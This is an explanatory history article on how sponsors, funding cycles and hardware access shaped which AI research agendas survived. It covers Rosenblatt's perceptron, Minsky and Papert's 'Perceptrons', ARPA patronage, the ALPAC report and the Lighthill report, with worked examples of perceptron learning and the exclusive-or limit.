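# How funding cycles and hardware access shaped which AI research agendas survived

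## How money and machines can decide which research survives

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build systems with abilities associated with human intelligence, such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. The field got its name in 1955, and for most of the time since then its researchers have depended on a few sponsors and on machines that most of them could not have bought themselves. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing, traces the idea of AI to private industry but credits public money with most of the field's growth. One military agency, ARPA (later DARPA), provided most of the American support from the 1960s through the 1990s.

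A research agenda, meaning a line of work with shared questions and methods, needs people, money and machines to continue. Some agendas in AI had all of these for decades, and others went without. The survivors may have been the better ideas, but an agenda can also end because nobody will pay for it or because no machine of its day can run it. In hindsight, it is hard to tell whether an agenda ended for one of these reasons or because its ideas were wrong.

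### One task, two programs

Much of the history centres on a rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks. Symbolic AI programs reason by applying explicit rules to symbols, such as words or logical statements. A neural network is a program of many simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from examples. Work on these networks is also called connectionism. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes a symbolic camp that long mocked and ostracised the connectionists.

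Suppose a program has to tell a T from an L, each drawn on a three-by-three grid with squares numbered 1 to 9, row by row. In the T, squares 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 are black. In the L, squares 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9 are black.

A symbolic programmer writes a rule that a letter is a T if the whole top row and the two squares below its middle are black, and another rule for the L. The program works at once, without any examples, and anyone can read the rules to see why it gave its answer. But if a smudge wipes out square 3, the rule for T no longer applies, and the programmer has to write a new one.

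A single unit of a neural network instead gives each square a number, called its weight, which starts at zero. The unit adds up the weights of the black squares and outputs "T" if the total is above zero and "L" if it is not. After a wrong output, a fixed procedure adds 1 to the weight of every black square if the letter was a T, or subtracts 1 if it was an L. If the T comes first, the total is 0 and the output is "L", which is wrong, so the weights of the T's five black squares go up to 1. When the L comes next, the weights of squares 1 and 8 add up to 2 and the output is "T", which is wrong again, so the weights of the L's five black squares go down by 1.

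| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black in the T | yes | yes | yes | | yes | | | yes | |
| Black in the L | yes | | | yes | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Weight after the T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight after the L | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The T now scores 3 and the L scores −3, so both outputs are right. The two squares that are black in both letters have ended up with a weight of zero, although nobody told the program which squares matter. A T with square 3 missing still scores 2, so the smudge does no harm. The perceptron, a neural network machine of the late 1950s, learned in much this way. The drawback is that the finished program is just a row of numbers, and while a patient reader can work out the reason for an answer from nine of them, nobody can do so from nine million.

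These programs have very different needs. A symbolic program needs people who can state the rules, often specialists in the subject, and tools for storing and rearranging expressions of unpredictable length. Early researchers found existing programming techniques very awkward for this, according to the National Research Council, so they invented languages built around lists. Lisp was the most effective, and it needed automatic memory management, which finds memory a program has finished with and frees it for reuse. Ordinary processors, which carry out one instruction after another, are good enough for following one rule to the next.

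A neural network needs examples, usually a great many, and a huge amount of simple arithmetic. A layer of 1,000 units reading 1,000 inputs has a million weights, so processing a single picture takes a million multiplications. This is a matrix multiplication, a table of weights times a column of inputs. None of the multiplications has to wait for another, so a machine that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor, which does few at once and fetches its data through a single channel to memory. In *The Hardware Lottery*, an essay written at Google, Sara Hooker (2020) blames this constraint for much of the long delay in recognising neural networks. Each weight takes part in only a few operations, and fetching it from memory takes far more resources than using it, according to *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023), an essay comparing computer chips with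 nervous systems.

### Four ways resources select ideas

Funding and hardware can affect an approach's survival in four ways. Sponsors choose which work to fund. Existing machines run some methods better than others. Only some groups have access to those machines. And the groups with funding train the next teachers and write the textbooks.

Sponsorship is the easiest of these to document, since grants leave records. It matters most when one sponsor dominates, because rejected applicants have nowhere else to apply. The National Research Council finds that DARPA's money helped make AI a legitimate field and influenced its scope, and that over the decades the agency moved from fundamental research at a few centres towards applied work with military uses. It also finds that this move both reflected and motivated changes within AI, so sponsors follow results as well as shaping them.

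How well a method fits the available software also matters. Until the mid-1990s, Hooker notes, AI departments expected their students to master Lisp or Prolog, both languages suited to logic. Writing a neural network in either was cumbersome, and connectionists had no clearly suitable language until Matlab arrived in 1992. This didn't force anyone to abandon neural networks, but it made every experiment harder. New hardware could remove this kind of handicap, but Hooker estimated that a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, a large investment in an unproven idea.

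Which research survives may also depend on who has access to the machines. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, engineers at Google DeepMind, write on the blog Computer Architecture Today that if a cloud company has a thousand idle chips, research that fits those chips is more likely to happen, while an idea that needs a new kind of chip may never be tried. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 5,357 papers on language processing, of which 111 won awards. Having ten times as many GPUs (graphics chips that do many simple operations at once) was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of an award, or roughly a 3.5% chance instead of the average of about 2%. Having a newer generation of chip showed no clear association with awards. These figures can't establish that more GPUs led to the awards, since groups with many chips probably also have more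 staff and better-known names.

Teaching is the slowest of the four, and it can outlast the grant that started it. Student numbers at the main American AI centres grew rapidly in the first decade of DARPA funding, and some of those students went on to teach. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) show how concentrated this training is in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*. They used an existing data set on the careers of 5,032 computer science professors in the US and Canada, half of whom earned their doctorates at 18 of the 205 departments. They then followed five research topics and found 241 cases of a department taking one up. In 88 of these (37%), the topic arrived with a newly hired professor who already worked on it, usually from a more prestigious university.

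Some of that would happen by chance, so the researchers shuffled the titles of papers at random and counted again. For mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for auctions and similar systems, 48% of the departments that adopted the topic did so by hiring, against 21% expected by chance. For deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers, the figures were 35% and 34%, so the study detected no effect. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the topic was so popular that existing staff simply switched to it, though their incomplete records may also have hidden an effect. Hiring can carry an idea from the centre of a field to its edges, but a sufficiently attractive idea may spread without it. The study also measured prestige rather than funding, although the two often go together.

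### The hardware lottery

Hooker coined the term hardware lottery for cases in which one idea beats its rivals "because it is suited to the available software and hardware", rather than because it is better. An idea that wins this way may still be the best one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, fit well with GPUs, and that this affected which designs became cheap and convenient enough to dominate research. The fit neither made the Transformer scientifically empty nor proved its rivals superior, according to the paper. A good idea also needs many things to go right at once, and it can look like a failure when the only thing missing is a suitable machine.

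Hooker's example from before AI is the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that the English inventor Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s. The design had a separate memory and processor, took instructions from punched cards and could choose its next step based on an earlier result. Babbage never built it, which Hooker attributes partly to his trouble getting sufficiently precise parts. A century later, engineers rediscovered the main ideas and had the electronics to make them work.

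The part about precision is doubtful, since Swade, in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*, finds no evidence for it from Babbage's time. As a curator at the Science Museum in London, Swade led a team that built Difference Engine No. 2, a simpler Babbage design for calculating mathematical tables. His colleagues measured parts that Babbage's engineer had made and found them consistent to within two thousandths of an inch. The team used modern manufacturing methods but held the new parts to a precision the Victorians could have reached. They also had to correct the drawings, because the mechanism for carrying tens could not have worked as drawn. The engine completed its first full calculation in November 1991. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that politics, economics and personalities had as much to do with Babbage's failure as technology did.

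By 1834 Babbage's first difference engine had cost the British government £17,470, at a time when a steam locomotive cost £784. According to Times Higher Education's *The building of a time machine*, the project had no budget and no completion date. It collapsed in 1833, with about half the parts made, when Babbage and his engineer fell out over payment for moving the workshop. The government withdrew in 1842, partly on the advice of the Astronomer Royal, who called the engine "worthless". Babbage was demoralised and never seriously tried to build the Analytical Engine. So in Hooker's example, sponsors may have mattered more than machines, though this is not quite settled, because the engine that worked in 1991 was a different and simpler one.

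The main objection to Hooker is the more general one that running well on machines people can build is part of what makes a method good. Nobody would call an aircraft design good but unlucky if it required a weightless engine. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* argues along these lines against Hooker by name. It holds that successful methods adapt general principles of learning to the available hardware, and that this hardware is not arbitrary, because physics constrains it. Memory takes up chip area, for instance, so large amounts of it close to the processor will always be expensive. The author admits to putting the case more strongly than they believe it, and grants that methods suited to brain-like hardware remain far less explored.

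In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a leading machine learning researcher, supports the objection with historical examples. He argues that the cost of computation has fallen so steadily that methods able to use more of it win in the long run. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search with special hardware, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did far more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. If Sutton is right, the neural network's need for computation was not only a handicap but also the reason the method kept improving.

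Treating fit with hardware as merit is a good reply to the view that luck alone decided which research survived, but it accounts less well for timing. A network that was too slow to use in one decade may run easily three decades later with the same equations. By this standard, its merit changed even though the idea did not, and in the meantime people lost their grants over it.

Physics limits which chips can be made, but within those limits manufacturers make what they expect to sell. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language-processing research, observes that a field's dominant approach shapes its new tools, and recommends writing algorithms for new platforms early to create a market for those platforms. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a loop in which algorithms that suit the hardware come to dominate, and companies then build chips even more specialised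 for those algorithms. They also take seriously the opposing argument that gains compound when everyone improves the same kind of machine, and that deep learning may have won fairly by delivering results.

Judging research on merit is also difficult because the standard of comparison can change. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) describe two hypothetical methods, one better with little data and the other better with a lot. Which is superior depends on how much data is used to test them. They argue that as deep learning rose, researchers increasingly tested all methods with plentiful data and computing, the conditions in which deep learning does best. Deep learning's successes are still real, but a claim about merit should state the conditions under which it holds.

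### How to recognise a resource effect

Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But some historical cases come close to an experiment. Sometimes researchers drop an idea for lack of money or machines, and it works once these become available. Sometimes two countries fund the same idea differently at the same time, and it does well in one and badly in the other.

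When an idea comes back, its return is evidence that a lack of money or hardware had held it back only if the idea is substantially the same. If it returns with new algorithms and much more data, those may explain its success, and the best check is to run the old method on the new machines. The order of events also matters. Sponsors often withdraw because results have disappointed them, and the loss of funding is then a symptom of the idea's decline. Comparisons between countries are most convincing when the difference in funding was unrelated to results and researchers in both places knew the same things. If an idea fades everywhere at once, regardless of how well it was funded, the more likely explanation is the idea itself or the limits of the time.

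Babbage's failure to finish a difference engine is hard to blame on lack of money alone. One of his designs worked in 1991, at a precision available to him, which is strong evidence that the principle was sound and that something else stopped him. But the Swedish father and son Georg and Edvard Scheutz, who had read about Babbage's work, finished a difference engine in 1843 with modest means. It had a wooden frame, they made it with hand tools and a primitive lathe, and it performed successfully before the Swedish Royal Academy. Swade notes that Babbage's engines were larger and more sophisticated. Even so, the scale of his design and the handling of his grant must be partly to blame.

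The evidence is also biased, because only a revival can prove that a shortage delayed an idea, and revivals happen only when somebody pays for them. Neural networks were revived, but when an approach never was, nobody can say whether it failed on its merits or still lacks the hardware it needs.

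## 1955 to 1970: military funding and the decline of neural network research

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which the Rockefeller Foundation paid for. Longer projects needed a richer sponsor, which in the United States of the 1950s usually meant the armed forces. Military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development money in that decade, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM. A small share of that money went to AI, and very few people received it.

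### Patronage without competition

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of symbolic AI, worked for the RAND Corporation, a non-profit organisation set up to support the US Air Force. RAND owned the JOHNNIAC, one of the first modern computers in the United States, and employed Clifford Shaw, the programmer who fitted their theorem-proving program into the machine's tiny memory. Researchers with equally good ideas but no such employer had no computer on which to test them.

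The US government created ARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. *Artificial Intelligence*, Everett's article for the agency's sixtieth anniversary, dates its AI work from 1963, when the programme manager J.C.R. Licklider funded Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a similar project at Stanford. Licklider had taught at MIT before joining ARPA. He later returned to MIT to run Project MAC, which by then included Marvin Minsky's AI group, and then went back to ARPA for a second term. ARPA awarded this funding without a formal competition and asked for no specific results. Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon worked, started well behind MIT and Stanford but had substantial ARPA funding by the 1970s.

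According to Communications of the ACM, the same informal method of funding also produced timesharing, computer graphics and the beginnings of the internet. But it put everyone outside the circle at a disadvantage. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, cites an estimate by the sociologist James Fleck that ARPA provided some 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. Fleck added that computers were so expensive that ARPA's preference for a few centres "effectively barred other groups from competing".

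### The Navy's perceptron

The Office of Naval Research sponsored Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, and presented his perceptron to the press in July 1958. The machine had not been built yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on the Weather Bureau's $2 million IBM computer. In 97 of 100 trials, the program correctly reported whether a square was on the left or the right of a field. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

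The real machine, the Mark I, had an artificial retina of 400 light sensors. Wires with fixed strengths ran from the sensors, mostly at random, to 512 association units, each taking input from up to 40 sensors. An association unit switched on if its input reached a threshold. The association units fed eight response units, which gave the answer. Only the connections into the response units changed as the machine learned. Rosenblatt made the wiring random on purpose because he believed the eye was wired this way, and he wanted to show that a perceptron, unlike a computer, needed no precise plan.

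To state the learning rule, let *vᵢ* be 1 if association unit *i* is on and 0 if it is off, and let *wᵢ* be the weight of its connection to a response unit. The response unit outputs 1 if the sum of all the products *wᵢvᵢ* is at least its threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A trainer compares this output *o* with the right answer *t* and changes each weight by

Δ*wᵢ* = η(*t* − *o*)*vᵢ*

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. With a step of 1, this is the procedure that separated the T from the L. The threshold can learn too, if the designer treats it as one more weight on an input that is always on.

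In 1960 Rosenblatt published a theorem about this rule. If any set of weights sorts the examples correctly, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections, whatever weights it starts with. Minsky, who became Rosenblatt's main opponent, did not believe the theorem at first but later expressed "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt's guess. The theorem does not apply when no such weights exist, and even when they do, training can still be slow.

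Two other groups built similar machines. Bernard Widrow and his doctoral student Marcian Hoff, at Stanford University, developed a rule of their own in 1960, in which the correction grows with the size of the error. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), then a separate organisation from the ARPA-funded AI laboratory at Stanford, started after Rosenblatt turned up uninvited and asked for engineers who could make a better weight. That request makes sense once one sees what a weight was. In the Mark I it was a dial turned by its own electric motor, and 512 of them took up a room. Olazaran gives these figures for the three projects:

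| Group | Machine | Adjustable weights | What stored a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory | Mark I | 512 | Dial turned by a motor |
| Widrow, Stanford University | Madaline | 1,000 | Resistor adjusted by electroplating |
| Rosen, SRI | Minos | 6,600 | Magnetic core with several holes |

Even the largest of these had far fewer than a million weights. Each machine was built to one design, so perceptron builders had to alter the hardware to try a different idea, while a symbolic researcher with a computer could just change the program. Rosen told Olazaran that his group had no computer on which to simulate a network when it began, and one arrived only in June 1964, near the end of the project. Part of this handicap was voluntary, since Rosenblatt thought the ordinary computer was the wrong model of the brain, though he did use computers for some simulations.

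### How large was the funding gap?

Olazaran interviewed two officials who had handled grants at the Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff recalled that the office had $40,000 or $50,000 to give, while ARPA could fund "hundreds of thousands, or even millions". Denicoff said Rosenblatt never attracted money on ARPA's scale because he was doing traditional science and offered no large practical benefit. Marshall Yovits, who had been responsible for the perceptron grant, agreed that Rosenblatt never got enough money for the machines he wanted.

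These recollections date from more than twenty years later, and they compare what two agencies could typically award, not what two laboratories received. Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, gave a conflicting account at a tribute after Rosenblatt's death in 1971, saying that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had enjoyed "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in research grants". That total may have included his other projects, which by then ranged from memory in rats to a search for planets around other stars. The gap was probably real, but these accounts are not precise enough to support an exact ratio.

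It is also unclear what additional funding would have achieved. Yovits thought that a large perceptron would have been pointless with the components of the time. Denicoff warned against assuming that a bigger grant would have meant more progress, because he had heard many researchers ask for one more year and one more million dollars.

### What one layer cannot do

Exclusive-or is the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 when both are the same. Take a single unit with weights *w₁* and *w₂* and threshold θ. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

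1. Both inputs off, output 0: 0 < θ
2. Only the first on, output 1: *w₁* ≥ θ
3. Only the second on, output 1: *w₂* ≥ θ
4. Both on, output 0: *w₁* + *w₂* < θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w₁* + *w₂* ≥ 2θ. The first condition makes θ positive, so 2θ is greater than θ. The sum *w₁* + *w₂* is therefore also greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no amount of training can find them.

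A network can compute exclusive-or with one extra unit between the inputs and the output. In one such network, both inputs connect to the output with weight 1, and the output threshold is 0.5. The extra unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output. With one input on, the total is 1 and the output unit fires. With both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it stays off. This was already known in 1969, and a 1961 review article by J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer and noted that several layers could compute any such function.

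Despite the proof, the Mark I might still have been able to compute exclusive-or, because one of the association units between its sensors and its response could happen to do the job of the extra unit. But the machine could not learn that wiring, so it could only have it by chance.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who joined him at MIT in 1963, spent years studying the limits of perceptrons. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), they analyzed how many points of the retina a single association unit must take input from for the whole machine to do a given task. Perceptrons were attractive because they combined many small local observations, and they lost this advantage on any task that required one unit to take input from the entire picture.

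Minsky and Papert proved that computing parity, which means determining whether the number of black points is odd or even, requires at least one association unit connected to every point on a retina of any size. Exclusive-or is parity for two points. The Mark I had 400 points and allowed at most 40 connections per unit, so it could not compute parity over its whole retina.

Connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece, was the more damaging case because it looks like something a seeing machine ought to manage. On a grid of 100 by 100, some units would need input from many hundreds of points each. Minsky and Papert showed that a machine whose units each cover only a small circle of the retina cannot detect connectedness. They drew a long figure whose left and right ends each come in two versions, and which is too long for any unit to cover both ends. With both ends in their first version,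 the figure is in two pieces. Changing either end joins it up, and changing both splits it again. Suppose the first figure gives the response unit a total of *s*, changing the left end adds *a*, and changing the right end adds *b*. Since no unit covers both ends, changing both adds *a* + *b*. To classify all four figures correctly, the machine needs *s* < θ, *s* + *a* ≥ θ, *s* + *b* ≥ θ and *s* + *a* + *b* < θ. These are the exclusive-or conditions again, with *s* in place of zero, and they fail for the same reason. The middle two totals and the outer two have the same sum, 2*s* + *a* + *b*, which would have to be both at least 2θ and less than 2θ.

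An ordinary computer can easily check whether a figure is in one piece. It marks one black point, then its black neighbours, then their black neighbours, and so on. If any black point is left unmarked, the figure is in more than one piece.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are no better. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or tell which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. This is a good answer for a model of human perception, but less good for a machine that the US Army was paying for in the hope of sorting map symbols and finding tanks in aerial photographs. In its own report, the SRI group singled out overlapping figures as a problem it had not solved.

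Block also complained that the book mistook the simplest perceptron, a first step, for the finished product. Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might yet discover a powerful learning theorem.

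### Did the book kill the field?

Seymour Papert, who co-wrote *Perceptrons*, said in *One AI or Many?* (1988) that the standard history of neural networks gave him "a role in a romantic story". In that history, the book exposed the exclusive-or problem, funding ran out and neural networks disappeared until the 1980s.

Neural network research was declining before *Perceptrons* appeared, the 1969 book often blamed for destroying the field. *Computers and Thought*, the main anthology of early AI, left out neural networks in 1963 because its editors found the field's progress "barely discernible". Two of the three main American groups had left the field by 1969. Widrow's was turning to other work by about 1965, and SRI's followed within a year or so. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out.

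Minsky and Papert may still have contributed to the decline before their book was published. Minsky had published the main objections in 1961 and had argued them against Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s. Researchers told Olazaran that these arguments had taken effect long before the book came out. Both men were also concerned about funding. Minsky recalled that the perceptron groups "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", and Papert later wrote that he and Minsky were driven partly by seeing funds and effort wasted on perceptrons.

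Olazaran argues that Minsky and Papert's theorems alone could not have settled the matter, because they applied only to networks with one layer. Their verdict on other networks rested on intuition, and Rosenblatt's side could counter with its own. On this account, Minsky and Papert's reading won because symbolic AI had ARPA's money, the computers and the leading departments behind it, while Rosenblatt had few allies left. In a later article in Social Studies of Science, Olazaran says the official view that neural networks had to be abandoned resulted from the rise of symbolic AI "with its resource allocation system and authority structure".

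His thesis belongs to a school of sociology which holds that a scientific controversy decides which side is technically superior, so technical superiority can never explain how the controversy ended. That premise rules out the rival explanation before any evidence is examined. Neural network research may have declined because nobody knew how to train a network with several layers, and no machine of the time could have run a large one.

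Much of the best evidence that researchers struggled to train multilayer networks comes from Olazaran's interviews. Widrow said that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Nils Nilsson, the main theorist of the SRI group, also made little progress, and Rosen called the problem the group's most critical. Rosenblatt listed it among the open problems in his 1962 book.

The small exclusive-or network illustrates the obstacle. When the final output is wrong, the trainer knows what the output unit should have done and can correct its weights, but doesn't know what the extra unit should have done. And because each unit is either on or off, a slight change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so the trainer can't tell whether the change was in the right direction. Widrow partly solved the problem by using a fixed second layer that took a majority vote. If three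 of five units voted wrongly, his procedure corrected whichever of the three was closest to changing its vote. He had no general rule for training both layers. Backpropagation, which later got around this difficulty, became widely known only in the 1980s.

SRI's experience comes closest to a test of the two explanations. From 1960 the Army gave Rosen's group a sizable contract, which paid for talented engineers and the largest network machine of the period. In one trial, Minos had to sort 75 slides of map symbols into 15 classes. After 75 passes through the training slides, it was still getting about five of them wrong each time. The trial ended when the projector broke. A decently funded group thus had the same difficulty as the others, which suggests that the missing method mattered more than missing money, at least until the middle of the decade. However, a group with a computer from the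 start could have tried many more methods.

Funding and status better explain what happened next. An unsolved problem normally gives researchers a reason to keep working on it, but in the United States hardly anyone did. Olazaran notes that in the 1970s neural network research stayed relatively strong in Europe, mostly as a branch of neuroscience and psychology, and continued in Japan. If the idea had simply been exhausted, research should have faded there too. The comparison is imperfect because many of these researchers wanted to explain brains and had less need for a working machine.

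### Where the three groups went

Widrow's group applied its learning rule to other problems that a single layer could solve. The rule worked well in antennas that adapted to suppress jamming signals, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used it in telephone equipment to cancel echoes and correct distorted signals. Later, even the cheapest modems contained what Widrow called a neural net with one neuron. Hoff left for Intel and received credit for inventing the microprocessor.

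As its Army money ran out, the SRI group moved from neural networks to symbolic AI. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it Lisp, and proposed a mobile robot controlled by symbolic programs. Rosen took eighteen months to two years to persuade ARPA to fund it, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew the group's past. The funding lasted six or seven years, and the robot, Shakey, made SRI one of the leading centres of symbolic AI. Much the same people at the same institute could get ARPA's support once they had switched approach, which is good evidence of what the agency was willing to fund. But Nilsson said that the group had already lost interest in neural networks by then and felt it had taken them about as far as it could.

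Rosenblatt continued almost alone. He planned a perceptron called Tobermory that would see, hear and speak, and its hardware filled a large room at Cornell. He then lost his grants, which O'Brien blamed on new limits on military research spending that came in around 1970. When Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in July 1971, the field lost the person with the strongest reason to answer *Perceptrons*.

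### The textbooks

Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* identifies seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. Their eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had done their doctorates under Minsky. Four of the eight worked at SRI, including Nilsson and Richard Duda, who had both worked on Minos. The next generation therefore learned AI partly from people who had worked on neural networks and given them up.

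In 1977, Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, published the most widely used of the seven. It did not mention neural networks, although Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision, two fields they now dominate. Its main rival, by Elaine Rich, a recent graduate of Carnegie Mellon, followed in 1983. Rich covered the subject in two sentences, writing that many people had tried to build learning programs that start from a random network, but that "none of them have met with any degree of success", and so she would not discuss them further.

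## 1966 to 1980: cuts to machine translation, British AI and open-ended US grants

Generous sponsors had helped symbolic AI outlast neural networks, but its own funding was not secure. Between 1966 and 1976, machine translation lost most of its American support, general AI research lost most of its British support, and DARPA stopped funding research on speech understanding. The American laboratories that kept their defence money had to accept more conditions on it.

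### Machine translation

By 1964, US agencies had supported machine translation, mainly from Russian into English, for about a decade. That year, at their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the three main sponsors: the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it, as Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC*.

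*Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the ALPAC committee, judged machine translation by whether it would soon save money or meet a practical need, rather than as basic science, because sponsors had funded most of the work for those reasons. The outcome then depended largely on whether the government was short of translations, and it was not. The employment office in Washington had about 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time one. In a survey of physics abstracts, 76% of the papers were already in English, and a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less.

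Machine translation was also slow and expensive. The Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and produce the text, while outside translators took at least 65 days. Reading uncorrected output took about twice as long as reading a good human translation. Using a machine saved a fixed amount of money per document, but the time lost grew with each reader, and ALPAC calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

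ALPAC also printed recent output from four systems and compared it with output from a 1954 demonstration, which was easier to read. Hutchins calls this comparison a major flaw, because the 1954 program handled only a small set of chosen sentences, while the later systems translated scientific text that nobody had prepared for them. Hutchins also disputes the committee's well-known figure of $20 million spent on machine translation and related subjects. Much of that sum probably went on computer equipment, and American research on machine translation may actually have cost $12 million to $13 million.

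None of ALPAC's nine recommendations was for research on fully automatic translation. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that the committee did not advocate spending more on it. Reviewers at the academy had feared that sponsors would also abandon computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, so Pierce added a recommendation to spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the field. He wanted four or five large centres, because experiments with miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive".

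Substantial US funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years after the 1966 ALPAC report. The report was only one cause, since projects at Harvard and the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended before it appeared, and Georgetown University's project had received no money after 1963. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

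One of the four systems that ALPAC compared was a forerunner of Systran, which the European Commission later adopted. Peter Toma, who developed the earlier system, had left the Georgetown project in 1962. Martin Lam, a former British civil servant, judged that Systran conveyed the meaning of official documents reasonably well, though people still had to edit the results. *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) credits Systran's ever-larger dictionaries and conventional computing more than AI. The need for editing confirmed ALPAC's judgment of translation quality, but ALPAC had considered only American officials' and scientists' need for translations from Russian. The Commission had to translate between many languages, which made rough translations worth correcting.

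### Lighthill's three categories

In Britain, the main sponsor of university science was the Science Research Council. By 1971 it was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for an independent opinion. Lighthill was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluids, and had no background in AI. He spent 39 working days on the task, for which he charged £491.40, according to the archival records that Agar (2020) cites in *What is science for?*

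Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it early in 1973 together with four responses. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces them all. He divided the field into three categories:

- Category A, advanced automation, covered programs with a practical purpose, such as reading print or working out the structure of a molecule.
- Category C, computer-based research on the central nervous system, covered models that psychologists and biologists could compare with data.
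- Category B, which stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", covered machines and programs that imitated human abilities without being useful or explaining the brain. Lighthill thought the only good reason to pay for it was what it contributed to A and C.

Lighthill found some respectable work in categories A (advanced automation) and C (computer-based research on the central nervous system), though less than researchers had promised. The work had succeeded where programmers supplied a lot of detailed knowledge about one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred chemical structures from laboratory measurements. Category C included neural network models that stayed close to biological evidence, so his report was more favorable to neural network research than the American AI textbooks of the 1970s were.

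Lighthill was scathing about category B. Robots needed a great deal of computer time just to tell everyday objects apart, and a general-purpose problem solver seemed "as remote as ever". He made a partial exception for a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that used ordinary English to discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table. But even this program needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a tiny world, and he did not believe the method would extend to a bigger one.

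### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical argument was that AI researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. If a program is looking for a way to solve a puzzle in 12 steps and has ten choices at each step, there are 10¹², or a trillion, possible paths. A computer that checks a million paths a second needs eleven and a half days to check them all. A computer ten times faster can check ten trillion paths in the same time, which extends the search by only one step, to 13.

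More generally, if there are *b* choices at each step, a computer *k* times faster can search log *k* / log *b* steps further in the same time. Reducing the number of choices helps much more. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for ignoring choices that look unpromising. If it leaves three of ten choices at each step, checking a trillion paths covers about 25 steps instead of 12. However, the program will miss the solution if the heuristic discards the right choice. Lighthill argued that good heuristics came from people who knew the subject, so the intelligence in a successful program was largely human.

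This is a strong argument against expecting faster machines to make general-purpose search practical. It is weaker for problems where a few more steps are enough, because a computer a million times faster can still search six steps further in the example above. Lighthill cited chess as evidence, noting that the best programs played only as well as a good club amateur. John McCarthy, who invented Lisp and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, also thought that master-level chess would take more than better search. But as Sutton noted, a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997.

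### The replies

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's categories left out AI's main scientific aim, which was to study information and problem solving independently of any application or any brain. For example, playing chess seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. McCarthy added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics were meant to reduce it. He also didn't consider a program's need for human knowledge a failure, because how to represent that knowledge in a computer was one of the field's central problems.

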